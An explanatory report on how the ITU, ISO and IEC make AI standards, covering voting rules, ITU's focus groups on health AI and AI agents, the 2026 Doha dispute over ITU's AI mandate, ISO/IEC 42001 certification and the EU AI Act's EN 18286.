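# AI standards work at the ITU, ISO and IEC in Geneva

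## The three organisations and how a standard is made

A technical standard is a document, adopted by consensus, that sets out requirements, guidance or definitions for a product, a process or a field of work. Standards for artificial intelligence (AI) cover subjects as varied as the field's vocabulary, the way a company manages the risks of its AI systems and the format software uses to compress images. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), all headquartered in Geneva, write or coordinate many of them.

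ITU, founded in 1865, is the United Nations agency for telecommunications and digital technology. It has 194 member states, and companies can join as "sector members". The part of ITU that writes technical standards is called ITU-T, and its formally approved standards are called "Recommendations".

ISO and the IEC are non-governmental organisations outside the United Nations. Each admits one member per country, called a "national body". The US member of ISO is the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private non-profit organisation; in other countries the member may be a government office. The IEC covers electrical and electronic technology, and ISO covers most other fields. Computing belongs to both, so in 1987 they set up a joint committee for information technology, JTC 1. Its subcommittee for AI is SC 42.

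### Who may propose, draft and vote

ISO and the IEC long shared a rulebook, with separate supplements for ISO, the IEC and JTC 1. On 5 October 2026, a single set of rules replaced all of these. ISO (2026) had announced the change to its members in May. The new *Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026) lets each national body choose its role in each committee. Participating members, or P-members, must vote and contribute to meetings, while observing members receive the documents and may comment.

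A company has no seat of its own. Its engineers take part through their national body, which can appoint them as experts to the working group that drafts a text. They act there in a personal capacity, not as their country's delegates. In a joint committee such as SC 42, each country has one vote, even if different organisations represent it in ISO and the IEC.

Outside organisations can apply for "liaison" status. Those in the highest category, A, may comment, appoint experts and propose new work, but may not vote. ISO lists ITU among SC 42's category A liaisons, together with the European Commission, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and Consumers International. A proposal for a new standard can also come from a national body, a committee or its secretariat, or the management of ISO or the IEC.

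ITU-T works differently because both governments and companies are members. Every four years, its members hold a World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly. Under ITU's *Resolution 1* (2022), the assembly sets up study groups, the standing committees that draft Recommendations, and gives each a list of "Questions" to work on. Each Question describes an area of study, and a Recommendation is formally an answer to all or part of a Question. Member states and sector members submit written contributions to the study group, which can delegate detailed drafting to smaller groups. ITU-T also runs temporary focus groups, open to non-members, which prepare material for a study group but cannot approve a standard.

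### From proposal to publication in ISO and the IEC

A new international standard passes through six stages. The table gives the periods and conditions under the October 2026 rules.

| Stage | Text | Who considers it | Time allowed | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | New work item proposal | P-members of the committee | 12 weeks; the chair may shorten this to 8 | Two-thirds of the P-members voting are in favour, and at least four or five of them (depending on the committee's size) nominate experts |
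| Preparatory | Working draft | Experts in a working group | No fixed period | Consensus in the group |
| Committee | Committee draft | Members of the committee, by comment | 8 to 16 weeks for each draft | Consensus among P-members, as the chair judges it |
| Enquiry | Enquiry draft | All national bodies | 12 weeks | Two-thirds of the P-members' votes are in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes are against |
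| Approval | Final draft | All national bodies | 6 weeks | Same two conditions as at enquiry |
| Publication | International standard | ISO or IEC head office | 6 weeks | Correction of any remaining errors |

At enquiry and approval, a draft can meet one of the two conditions and still fail the other. Suppose that 30 P-members and 10 other national bodies vote. If 20 P-members vote in favour and 10 against, the draft just reaches the two-thirds majority, but the votes against already make up a quarter of the 40 votes. One more vote against, from a country that takes no part in the committee, would defeat the draft. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments do not count. An older ISO guide to voting gives the same thresholds for enquiry.

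A draft that passes the enquiry vote and needs no technical changes skips the approval vote and goes to publication. If it does need technical changes, the committee normally revises it and sends out a final draft. The technical content is then fixed, and national bodies can only accept or reject the draft.

Before those ballots, a draft's progress depends largely on consensus, which ISO and the IEC define as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from an important part of the interests concerned. It need not be unanimous. The committee's leaders decide whether an objection counts as sustained opposition. If it does, they must try in good faith to resolve it, but they may go ahead if they fail. The objector can appeal. Patents can also delay a text. Under a patent policy that ISO and the IEC share with ITU, if a standard would require the use of a patented invention,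 whoever proposed the standard must ask the owner to state that it is willing to negotiate licences on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.

The default voting and comment periods, from proposal to final vote, add up to 38 weeks if one committee draft is enough. Most of the remaining time goes to drafting and handling comments. A project now has up to 36 months to get through most of the process and reach the approval stage. This deadline can be extended once, by up to 12 months, and the head office automatically cancels a project that misses it. SC 42's standards from before October 2026 followed earlier rules, which had several timetables.

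Committees can also publish lesser documents more quickly. A technical specification suits a subject that is still developing and needs a two-thirds majority of the P-members voting. A technical report needs only a simple majority, but it cannot contain requirements or recommendations, only information. The difference matters in a young field like AI, where a document with an ISO/IEC number may be a survey that sets no requirements to comply with.

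### Two ways to approve an ITU Recommendation

In ITU-T, the approval process depends on the subject of the text. The alternative approval process is the default. A draft revision of the procedure reserved the traditional approval process for Recommendations with policy or regulatory implications (ITU, 2023). The edition that followed in January 2024 left the alternative process itself unchanged (ITU, 2024).

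The alternative process begins when a study group meeting "consents" to a draft, meaning that it finds the text mature enough. According to ITU's *About AAP*, a "last call" of normally four weeks follows, in which member states and sector members may comment. Associates, a more limited class of member, may also comment then but may not take part in later phases. If no one objects, the text becomes a Recommendation without a ballot. If there are substantial comments, the study group's experts try to resolve them. The chair, with ITU's staff, then chooses either an additional review of normally three weeks or a decision at the next study group meeting. The meeting can also move the draft to the traditional process.

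The traditional process gives governments much more influence. The director of ITU-T's secretariat formally consults the member states, as set out in ITU's *TAP Consultation, TAP approval (WTSA Resolution 1)* (2019). At least 70 per cent of the replies must support considering the text for approval, and the decision at the study group's meeting must then be unopposed. Texts on the international telephone numbering system entered this process in February 2025, and ITU recorded that guidelines on the economic and policy aspects of the Internet of Things entered it in April.

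Approval at ITU takes about eight weeks on average by the alternative route and about nine months by the traditional one, according to The IT Law Wiki, an undated secondary source. The shorter figure fits the official review periods. Neither average includes the time a study group spends drafting, so the eight weeks at ITU are not directly comparable with the three years at ISO.

### What force a standard has

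ISO, IEC and ITU standards are voluntary unless something else makes them binding. A legislature can write a standard into law, a city can require it in a public tender, and a hospital can make it a term of its contract with a software supplier. National bodies may republish an ISO or IEC standard as their own, but that alone does not make it binding.

The International Telecommunication Regulations, a treaty between ITU's member states, refer to ITU-T Recommendations, but under Article 1.4 these references do not give the Recommendations the same legal status as the treaty. The European Union's AI Act attaches legal effects to certain European standards, but an ISO/IEC standard does not acquire those effects automatically.

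The most general legal duty to use international standards comes from trade law. Under Article 2.4 of the World Trade Organization's (WTO) Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a government that needs a mandatory technical regulation must use the relevant international standard, or the relevant parts of it, as a basis if the standard exists or is about to be completed. The government may depart from the standard where it would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to achieve a legitimate objective, for instance because of climate, geography or fundamental technological problems. If a regulation serves an aim such as safety and follows international standards, Article 2.5 creates a presumption that it is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade, though another country may try to rebut that presumption.

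So the duty falls on governments, not companies, and it does not require any government to regulate AI. It is also uncertain how much AI the duty covers, because the agreement applies to products. A medical scanner with a built-in AI model is clearly a product, but a chatbot sold as an online service may well fall outside the agreement.

The agreement does not list the organisations whose standards count as international. The WTO committee that oversees it instead adopted six principles for judging them: transparency, openness, impartiality and consensus, effectiveness and relevance, coherence, and attention to the needs of developing countries. ISO and IEC present their procedures as safeguarding these principles. Long ballots and the duty to answer every comment slow the process, but they support the claim that the resulting standards deserve special treatment in trade law.

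### What "Geneva-based" means

The ITU and IEC secretariats are in Geneva, and ISO's is in the suburb of Vernier. The ISO and IEC secretariats send enquiry and final drafts to the national bodies, publish the finished standards and cancel late projects. Dues from national bodies pay for most of this work. The experts' time and travel are additional costs.

Much of the drafting happens outside Geneva. A national body provides the secretariat for each ISO or IEC committee, and ANSI does this for SC 42 from an office in Washington. ANSI also provides JTC 1's secretariat, for which ISO/IEC's *Consolidated JTC 1 Supplement 2024* (2024) lists a New York address. SC 42 met in Tokyo in October 2019 and in Berlin in April 2023, and ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) recorded six online plenary meetings in between. In November 2024, the leaders of SC 42's five main working groups came from Canada, the United States,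 Ireland, Japan and China.

An American organisation runs SC 42's secretariat, and the committee's chair, Wael Diab, is also from the United States. Both the secretariat and the chair must set aside their national positions. The chair has no vote, and the United States has only one vote in the committee. But the secretariat prepares drafts for circulation, compiles the comments and proposes what to do next, and the chair judges whether there is consensus, so both can influence how a text develops even when they act neutrally. If two or more P-members disagree with how the leaders want to proceed, they can force a discussion at a meeting.

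ITU-T does more of its work in Geneva, though its study groups may meet abroad if a member invites them. Its standardization assembly also changes location. It met in Geneva in 2022 and in New Delhi in October 2024, according to ITU's *Proceedings of the World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly* (2024).

### How much of the work concerns AI

ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026), which the secretary-general submitted to the ITU Council in March 2026, counts over 470 "AI standards and related publications". This figure combines published documents with those still in development, and standards with other kinds of publication, without giving a separate total for each. The number of approved AI standards must be smaller, but the report gives no basis for working out by how much. The count is also ITU's own, and the report makes a case for more funding for ITU's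 AI work.

Study Group 21, which deals with multimedia, accounts for more than 150 AI-related Recommendations. Its work includes JPEG AI, an image-coding system it develops jointly with ISO and the IEC. Much of the rest is closer to telecommunications, ITU's traditional field. Study Group 13 works on AI in future networks, Study Group 12 on machine-learning models that predict the quality of a call or connection, and Study Group 11 on AI tools for signalling and testing. Much of what ITU calls AI standards work therefore consists of telecommunications standards that use AI. Newer projects go beyond telecommunications. Study Group 5 has a standard for assessing the environmental impact of AI systems, and Study Group 17 is drafting standards on security threats and identity management for AI agents, which carry out tasks with limited human direction.

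## ITU's focus groups on AI and the limits its member states set

Some of ITU's newer AI work starts in focus groups. A parent study group sets up each focus group and receives its results. Non-members may take part, including hospitals, universities and start-ups.

Under ITU's terms of reference, the group on AI agents launched in July 2026 works in English and, as far as possible, online. It announces meetings at least four weeks ahead and approves deliverables by consensus. When it closes, it sends its parent body a final report with the complete set of deliverables.

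For a deliverable to become a Recommendation, the study group then has to turn it into a draft of its own and put that draft through one of ITU's two approval processes. Members can change the content along the way or leave it unused. ITU's *Overview of the FG-AI4H deliverables* (2023), itself a focus group deliverable, includes a notice that its text is informative and that Recommendations should cite it only in their bibliographies. A Recommendation therefore cannot make the text binding on its users just by referring to it.

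### The focus group on AI for health

ITU's longest test of this method on an AI subject outside telecommunications was in medicine. At a meeting in Ljubljana in July 2018, Study Group 16 set up the Focus Group on Artificial Intelligence for Health as a partnership with the World Health Organization (WHO). The group was meant to develop a standardised framework for assessing AI used in diagnosis, triage and treatment decisions, according to ITU's *Focus Group on "Artificial Intelligence for Health"*. Anyone could take part for free. The group met 19 times and closed on 30 September 2023.

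Its working groups dealt with matters common to all medical AI, such as regulation and clinical evaluation, while 24 topic groups each took one medical use, such as malaria detection, falls among the elderly, snakebite or dental diagnostics. Each topic group was to write a description of its task, covering the input data, the reference answers (the "gold standard"), the training and test data and the evaluation method. The general documents covered an AI system's life cycle, from ethics and regulation through data, training and testing to wider adoption, and the topic descriptions were meant to try out this general advice on particular cases.

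For symptom assessment software, which asks users about their symptoms and suggests possible causes and how urgently to seek care, such a description has to settle the test cases and how to score them. A test case might describe a 50-year-old with chest pain and list the causes and level of urgency that a panel of doctors had agreed on. One score could count how often the agreed cause appears among the software's first few suggestions, and another how often the software underestimates the urgency. These choices affect which programs do well. A program that sends everyone to hospital, for example, would do perfectly on the second score but be of little use.

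People from Ada Health and Healthily, two companies with symptom-checking products, edited the symptom-assessment document. Employees of Tencent and of Infervision, a Chinese medical AI company, edited the drafts on endoscopy and chest scans. Companies know the technology and often have time to contribute, but these companies were also helping to define the tests their own products might face.

### Testing on data that developers cannot see

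As its main safeguard, the group planned to hold a test data set for each use case that AI developers could not see. Developers would have to submit their models to be tested on it. A developer who has the test cases can train a model on them, deliberately or by accident, and the model may then score well without being able to handle new patients.

For this, the group needed criteria for accepting data, rules for annotating it, safeguards for patients' privacy and a platform for running the models. ITU's overview records how far the main documents on data and evaluation had progressed when the group closed.

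| Document | Purpose | Last update | Status in September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data requirements | Criteria for accepting data submitted to the group | March 2023 | Approved |
| Data handling | Complying with privacy law and keeping the test data secret | March 2023 | Approved |
| Evaluation considerations | Introduction to benchmarking and requirements for a platform | March 2023 | Approved |
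| Evaluation process description | Review of evaluation principles and methods | May 2020 | Archived |
| Technical test specification | How to test an AI model on a computer | May 2023 | Approved |
| Assessment methods reference | Finding and reducing bias in algorithms | September 2022 | Archived |
| Clinical evaluation | Best practices and open problems in clinical evaluation | March 2023 | Approved |
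| Assessment platform | Development of the platform for the topic groups | May 2020 | Archived |

The group agreed on rules for the hidden data and requirements for a platform, but never approved the document on the platform itself. The archived reference on assessment methods also appears in the overview under another title, as a playbook for a second round of trial audits of medical AI.

A separate Open Code Initiative was building parts of the platform as a "digital public good", and this work passed to the group's successor under the name Open Code Infrastructure, so the archived document does not prove that the software failed. But on its page about the group, ITU still says the software "will support" assessment of algorithms on the platform, and it reports no benchmark in routine use.

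Even a working platform would have measured only how well a model interprets hidden images, not whether patients fare better when doctors use it. This was one reason the group dealt with clinical evaluation in a separate document. The group also planned to hold sensitive medical records, but focus groups are temporary, so a lasting benchmark would have needed a permanent host to look after the data.

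### What the health group left behind

ITU says the group produced 36 deliverables. The list at the end of the overview marks 32 numbered documents as approved or published, including 15 of the 24 topic descriptions, and 19 as archived. Four other approved documents, three on dentistry and one on digital technology in the COVID-19 emergency, would bring the total to 36. The overview is inconsistent about one of the 15 topic descriptions, on dermatology, which another of its lists marks as not approved.

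The focus group's finished documents are mostly guidance. They include a common vocabulary, an overview of regulation, a specification for the software life cycle and good practices for manufacturers and regulators. The clearest link to a WHO publication is the ethics deliverable, which a WHO official edited and which has the same title as WHO's June 2021 guidance, *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health*. WHO staff also edited the regulatory overview. WHO guidance can reach health ministries and regulators without first becoming an ITU Recommendation, so the number of Recommendations alone would be a poor measure of the group's influence.

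In July 2023, shortly before the focus group closed, ITU, WHO and the World Intellectual Property Organization launched the Global Initiative on AI for Health to continue the group's work. In its March 2026 report to the ITU Council, ITU classes the initiative as "pre-standardization" and says it aims to promote standardised guidelines, encourage collaboration between sectors and bring in more of the health and AI communities. This strand of ITU's health AI work was therefore still at the stage before formal standards eight years after the focus group began. The initiative's September 2026 meeting was in Hangzhou, China.

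### Trust and identity for AI agents

The Focus Group on Trust and Identity for Humans and Agentic AI, launched in July 2026, has a narrower technical subject. Its parent group is Study Group 17, which handles security. The agents it covers act on a user's behalf, often by calling other programs or agents.

Most existing identity systems were designed for people or for fixed services such as websites. According to ITU, they do not fully cover authority that passes from one AI agent to another, or trust that has to change with an agent's behaviour. For example, someone might tell an agent to book a hotel room for no more than 200 euros, and that agent might have a second agent make the payment. The hotel then needs to know whom the second agent represents, whether that person authorised the payment and whether the authority is still valid.

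The group is to produce five kinds of output:

- Reports on use cases and the technical requirements that follow from them
- Designs for identity systems, and for the way agents find and check one another
- Frameworks for establishing, reviewing and withdrawing trust
- Machine-readable formats for exchanging information about trust and identity policies
- Guidelines, measures of trustworthiness and recommendations for future standards

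An annex suggests more specific projects, though the group is not committed to them. One would examine how X.509, ITU's standard for the digital certificates that websites use to prove their identity, might be extended to agents. Another would look for security gaps in open-source agents. A third would study payments by agents, including schemes from Mastercard and Visa. The annex also proposes a data model for signs that an agent is departing from its normal behaviour, and a framework for deciding when a person must step in, what records to keep and who is accountable.

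The terms of reference rule out three subjects: protocols for AI agents, AI governance, and digital identity documents and their contents, which ITU regards as a national matter. The governance exclusion is hard to apply, because one project in the annex would connect technical controls with "governance structures", including oversight and escalation, and human oversight is among the group's main outputs. The group seems to be allowed to build the means of control but not to decide what rules agents should obey. Specifying when an agent must ask a person for permission falls very close to the line between the two.

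The group's first meeting was planned for Paris in November 2026.

An obvious objection to this way of working is that it is slow. The health group ran for more than five years, and formal drafting in a study group takes additional time. Companies already deploy AI agents and release new models every few months. By the time a standard arrives in 2031, it might describe systems nobody uses any more, or the largest companies might have settled on their own methods.

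ITU's terms of reference partly address this objection. Once the group identifies a possible deliverable, it must consider early which organisation, inside or outside ITU, should develop it further. The group might therefore hand over a useful specification before the final report. Study Group 17 is already drafting its own standards on agents and does not have to wait for the focus group. The two groups may duplicate each other's work, and their chairs are to resolve overlaps case by case. Early handover would shorten the wait between the two stages, but the study group would still have to draft a text that its members accept.

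### Resolution 214 and ITU's mandate on AI

ITU's member states decide how far it may go beyond such technical questions. They set its direction at the Plenipotentiary Conference, its highest decision-making body, which meets every four years. The 2022 conference in Bucharest adopted Resolution 214, *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/information and communication technologies* (2022).

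The resolution gives ITU two main tasks, both "within its mandate and core competencies". ITU is to continue its work on AI related to telecommunications, including AI that makes networks more efficient, and to foster the kind of telecommunications sector that AI systems need to operate. It is also to share information, particularly with developing countries, and to work with other United Nations agencies on AI for sustainable development. The secretary-general must report on this work to the ITU Council every year. Other organisations listed as active in AI include the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the UN's education and culture agency UNESCO, and JTC 1, the parent committee of SC 42.

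The resolution neither specifically authorises nor forbids work on AI governance, regulation or ethics. Its scope depends largely on whether one reads "related to telecommunications" narrowly, to cover AI that manages a mobile network, or broadly, to cover almost any AI service that people reach through the internet.

ITU's activities now extend well past the narrow reading. In October 2025 it launched a course on AI governance in Geneva, in which participants from 33 countries draft five-year governance roadmaps. ITU also supports national AI strategies and shares the secretariat of two UN bodies, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a scientific panel on AI. In the March 2026 report, ITU based this work on several mandates, including resolutions of the UN General Assembly and of ITU's own conferences on standardization and development. After the ITU Council considered an earlier account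 of work under Resolution 214, ITU reported that the Council had called for it to expand its AI activities further.

### The dispute in Doha

The next Plenipotentiary Conference met in Doha from 9 to 27 November 2026 and had six proposals for Resolution 214 before it. The United States submitted the most far-reaching one. Anthony Rutkowski, a consultant who opposed it, identified it as Addendum 10 to the United States' *Proposals for the work of the Conference* (2026), which ITU posted on 25 October.

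According to the summary of Rutkowski's CircleID article *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution* (2026), the proposal would have replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", removed references to shared concerns and prohibited ITU work supporting AI governance, regulation and ethics. This is an opponent's description, and a ban's effect would depend heavily on its exact wording. The governance course and ITU's help with national AI strategies seem the most likely to have been affected, while standards for image compression or network management would probably have continued. The agents group already excludes AI governance, but its work on human oversight and accountability might have drawn objections.

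The change of term would also have made the resolution a poor description of the work ITU has been doing. "Superintelligence" usually means AI that far exceeds human ability, and most of the AI in telephone networks does not fit that definition.

The United States had itself helped create the resolution. According to CircleID, the 2022 text combined a proposal from the United States and Canada with one from Europe. The European draft, CEPT's *Draft New Resolution [EUR-2]* (2022), came from the European Conference of Postal and Telecommunications Administrations, and its title already linked AI to telecommunications.

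The other five proposals in 2026 came from the African Telecommunications Union, CEPT, Australia, the Arab States, and China, India and Viet Nam acting together. Rutkowski called them "modest". The EU's position, at least, was less restrictive than the American one. In *EU Lines to Take in view of the ITU Plenipotentiary Conference 2026* (2026), the Council of the European Union supported ITU's work with other UN agencies on "trustworthy and human-centric AI", provided ITU kept to its mandate and did not duplicate others' work. The Council also wanted ITU's decisions to be consistent with existing regulatory frameworks, and named the EU's AI Act as one whose aims it was building on.

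There is a reasonable case for limits, since ITU's expertise is in telecommunications and the OECD, UNESCO and SC 42 were already working on AI principles and standards when Resolution 214 was adopted. The American position also fits a wider resistance to a larger ITU. In February 2026 Arielle Roth, the US official in charge of telecommunications policy, said that the United States would fight any move to make ITU an internet regulator (Convergencialatina, *United States to fight ITU move to become internet regulator*, 2026). But many of ITU's member states have little influence in the OECD or in SC 42's working groups, and governments with few AI specialists may find ITU's training and advice hard to replace.

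The conference ended with an agreement on AI. Gibson (2026) reported in *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* that ITU's priorities for the next four years include the "secure and interoperable use of AI technologies". They also include supporting international AI standards and best practices that make communications technology more efficient and resilient, and helping developing countries build AI skills. Arete News' *ITU expands global digital agenda from AI to lunar communications* (2026) described the result as an expansion of ITU's AI work.

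Of the 179 member states that took part, 158 signed the Final Acts, the conference's formal decisions, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* (2026). ITU posted a provisional version on 27 November but restricted access to authorised users, so the binding details are not public. The published priorities refer to "AI technologies", which suggests that the conference did not replace the term throughout ITU's work. They do not mention governance, regulation or ethics in connection with AI, so they do not show whether the revised resolution restricts ITU's work on those subjects.

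## The joint ISO/IEC committee on AI and its management standard

SC 42's scope covers AI as a whole, whereas ITU's members disagree over how far ITU may go beyond telecommunications. JTC 1 voted to create SC 42 at a meeting in Vladivostok in 2017, and SC 42 first met in Beijing in April 2018. According to its *SC 42 Strategic Business Plan* (2024), the committee added societal concerns to its programme of work at the Beijing meeting, in response to comments from ISO's technical management board. SC 42 leads JTC 1's work on AI and advises other ISO and IEC committees that use AI in their own fields, such as railways or medical equipment.

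Five working groups draft most of the standards, covering foundational standards, data, trustworthiness, applications and the computing methods behind AI. SC 42 has also formed joint groups with other committees where their subjects overlap. These groups cover software testing, health informatics, language processing and functional safety, which concerns systems that must prevent a machine from hurting people when something fails. Wael Diab has chaired SC 42 from the start, and his term runs to the end of 2027.

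In December 2020, ISO listed 6 published SC 42 standards, 22 in development and 31 participating members. By September 2024, the committee counted 32 published documents, 44 active projects and more than 800 experts. Its business plan gives the number of participating members as 40 in one place and 45 in another, and lists 25 observers.

The figures for 2026 measure slightly different things. BSI's *ART/1*, the page of the British committee that follows SC 42, listed 45 published documents in June, but that committee also covers European and British work. In the same month, ISO credited SC 42 with 59 standards that contribute to the United Nations' development goals. SC 42 published 12 documents in the year to September 2024, and at that pace it would have passed 50 by mid-2026.

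### From vocabulary to requirements

ISO/IEC 22989 (2022) defines the field's basic terms, which other standards use. On its scale of automation, a system that carries out its whole task without outside intervention has "full automation". The standard reserves "autonomy" for a system that can change its own goals or its intended field of use. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) warns against confusing the two. Under these definitions, an AI agent that books a trip unaided is highly automated, even if its maker advertises it as autonomous.

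Two other documents give advice but contain no requirements, so an auditor cannot certify a company against them. ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) adapts ISO's general guide to risk management, which defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) explains how to assess an AI system's possible effects on individuals, groups and society. A bank with a loan-approval model might use 23894 mainly to think about bad debts and lawsuits, and 42005 to think about applicants the model wrongly turns down.

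Some of SC 42's work deals with the model itself. ISO/IEC TS 4213 (2022) describes ways to measure how well a model sorts cases into classes. ISO/IEC 24029-2 describes mathematical methods for checking whether a neural network's output stays stable when its input changes slightly. These documents make measurements easier to compare, but developers and their customers must generally still decide what score is good enough.

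ISO/IEC 42001 contains requirements, and organisations can be certified against it. SC 42 set up an advisory group on the idea for the standard in October 2019 and approved the project plan a year later (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). ISO and the IEC published the standard in December 2023.

### How ISO/IEC 42001 works

A management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to set goals and check whether it meets them. ISO/IEC 42001 has the same structure as ISO's standards for quality management and information security, so a company that already follows one of those can reuse much of its paperwork. The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, which follow the plan-do-check-act cycle. Clauses 4 to 7 cover planning and preparation, clause 8 operation, clause 9 checking and clause 10 correction.

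Suppose a hospital buys a model for its emergency department. The model reads a patient's vital signs and the nurse's notes and suggests how urgently the patient needs a doctor.

Under clause 4, the hospital decides what its management system will cover. It identifies the people with a stake in the model, including patients, nurses and the supplier, and records that it uses the model but did not develop it. It might limit the scope to the emergency department and leave out the AI its radiologists use. Clause 5 requires top management to adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities, so the medical director might become responsible for the triage model.

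Most of the analysis happens under clause 6. The hospital sets criteria for acceptable risk and assesses what could go wrong, such as the model underestimating heart attacks in older women with unusual symptoms. It also carries out an impact assessment covering the consequences for individuals, groups and society. Here it might find that the model works less well when a patient speaks little of the local language and the nurse's notes are short. The hospital must consider these results in its risk assessment.

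Next, it chooses measures to reduce the risks. It might leave the final decision to the nurse and have a doctor review a sample of cases every month. It must compare its choices with the 38 controls in Annex A, which fall into nine areas.

| Area | Number of controls | Example at the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| AI policies | 3 | Review the AI policy at planned intervals |
| Internal organisation | 2 | Give nurses a way to report concerns about the model |
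| Resources | 5 | Record the data, software, computers and skills the system depends on |
| Impact assessment | 4 | Assess the effects on different groups of patients |
| System life cycle | 9 | Test the model before use and keep logs afterwards |
| Data | 5 | Record where data came from |
| Information for others | 4 | Plan how to inform staff and patients about incidents |
| Use of AI | 3 | Make sure staff use the model only for its intended purpose |
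| Suppliers and customers | 3 | Agree which problems the supplier must fix |

The controls are not all compulsory. The hospital lists those it needs in a "statement of applicability" and explains why it included or excluded each control. Since it does not train models, it might exclude the control on preparing training data. It may also add controls of its own.

Clause 7 covers the staff, training and documents needed to carry out the plan. Under clause 8, the hospital puts the plan into practice and repeats its risk and impact assessments at planned intervals and after significant changes, such as a new version of the model. Under clause 9, it monitors the results, carries out internal audits and reports to top management. If an internal audit finds that nobody reviewed the August cases, clause 10 requires the hospital to correct the problem, look for its cause and prevent it from happening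 again.

### What a certificate shows

The hospital hires a certification body, since ISO and the IEC do not issue certificates. The certification body normally audits the hospital in two stages. The auditors first read the documents and judge whether the hospital is ready. They then visit, interview staff and check samples of records to see whether people follow the procedures. The hospital must deal with any serious failings before it receives a certificate. The certificate usually lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year. ISO/IEC 42006 (2025), another SC 42 standard, sets additional requirements for the bodies that carry out these audits.

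The certificate is evidence that the hospital has assigned responsibility for the model, assessed its risks and set up a way to find and correct problems. This is useful because a hospital without logs or a procedure for reporting errors may not notice that a model has become worse after an update. But the certificate covers only the chosen scope, and a patient could wrongly assume that it also applies to the AI in radiology.

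The certificate also does not show how accurate the model is. Suppose the hospital decides that the model may rank no more than 2 per cent of urgent patients as non-urgent. The auditors can check whether the hospital measured this rate and acted when it was too high, but they do not run the model on a new set of patients. Another hospital could set its limit at 5 per cent and, in principle, receive the same certificate. A test on hidden data, of the kind that ITU's health group planned, would measure the model's errors directly.

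### Why the EU wrote its own standard

The EU's AI Act classes emergency triage as a high-risk use. Article 17 of the act requires providers of high-risk systems, in this case the supplier of the model, to have a quality management system. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not legally satisfy this duty.

For a standard to have that effect, the European Commission must first request it from the European standards organisations, chiefly CEN and CENELEC, whose joint AI committee is JTC 21. After they publish it, the Commission reviews it and can cite it in the EU's Official Journal. Once it does, authorities must presume that a provider who follows the standard meets the legal duties it covers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this shifts the burden of proof to the authorities.

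Europe has adopted ISO/IEC 42001, and BSI's *BS EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026) describes the European edition as technically identical to the original. Adoption does not by itself link a standard to EU law, and the Estonian standards body's entry for the same text, EVS (2026), lists no related directive or regulation.

The Commission's explanation is that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match those of the quality management system in the act. The Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Commission's research service, found that existing international standards tend to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, whereas the act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A supplier could manage its own legal and financial risks well and still sell a model that harms patients. ISO/IEC 42001 partly answers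 this objection by requiring an impact assessment, but the organisation has a lot of freedom to decide what to do about the results.

The freedom to choose from a list of controls, which ISO/IEC 42001 gives providers, is a problem for a legal standard. Adam Leon Smith, who has edited several SC 42 documents, explained while the European alternative was being drafted that it could not allow this choice. His *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* says that "quality" in the new standard means compliance with the AI Act.

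This alternative is EN 18286, the first European standard written for the act. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It covers only the quality management duty in Article 17, so a provider still has to show by other means that its system meets the act's other requirements, such as those on data and accuracy. EN 18286 includes a mapping to ISO/IEC 42001, so companies that already use that standard do not have to start again, according to BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026).

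The rest of the European programme is late. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the two bodies took exceptional measures in October 2025 to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. They asked for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The draft on logging did not reach the enquiry stage until 28 May 2026. The draft on risk management was open for comment in Germany until 11 November, and iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the standard's expected publication date as 30 March 2027.

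The EU has also given companies more time. The act's requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems will now apply from 2 December 2027 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). Those for AI built into regulated products will apply from August 2028. The Commission cited EN 18286 about three months after its adoption. If the risk management standard appears on schedule and the Commission takes as long to cite it, companies will have about five months to apply it before the December 2027 deadline.

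SC 42 still has a part in this programme through two drafts that are going through both the European and international processes. One covers the logging of AI systems (ISO/IEC 24970) and the other covers evaluating language-processing systems. The European risk management standard, in contrast, expressly excludes managing risks faced by organisations, according to the German standards body DIN.

### Who takes part

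Critics of AI standards work often complain that company experts outnumber people from civil society and poorer countries. SC 42's published totals only partly show whether this is true, because the figure of more than 800 experts does not separate company employees from academics, officials or campaigners.

SC 42 had 8 outside organisations as liaisons in the highest category in December 2020 and 26 in June 2026. Consumers International and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) were among them on both dates. Most of the newcomers are industry associations, technical bodies or international organisations, such as MedTech Europe, the aviation group EUROCAE and UNESCO. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law has a more limited status that lets it take part in a working group. Consumer and civil society groups can take part, but they are a small minority of the liaisons, and no liaison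 may vote.

More than a third of the committee's members come from developing countries. The committee holds its main meetings partly online, with about half of the roughly 250 participants attending remotely, and runs free workshops twice a year, both of which lower the cost of taking part. But membership does not necessarily bring influence over drafts. Of the 13 people who led or co-led SC 42's working groups and joint groups in November 2024, 11 came from high-income countries, one from China and one from South Africa.

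Money probably explains part of this gap, since an expert needs an employer or a grant to pay for months of work. The EU's StandICT programme has given more than €7 million to over 900 European standards experts, or roughly €8,000 each. This helps independent Europeans compete with company staff but doesn't help an engineer in Kenya.

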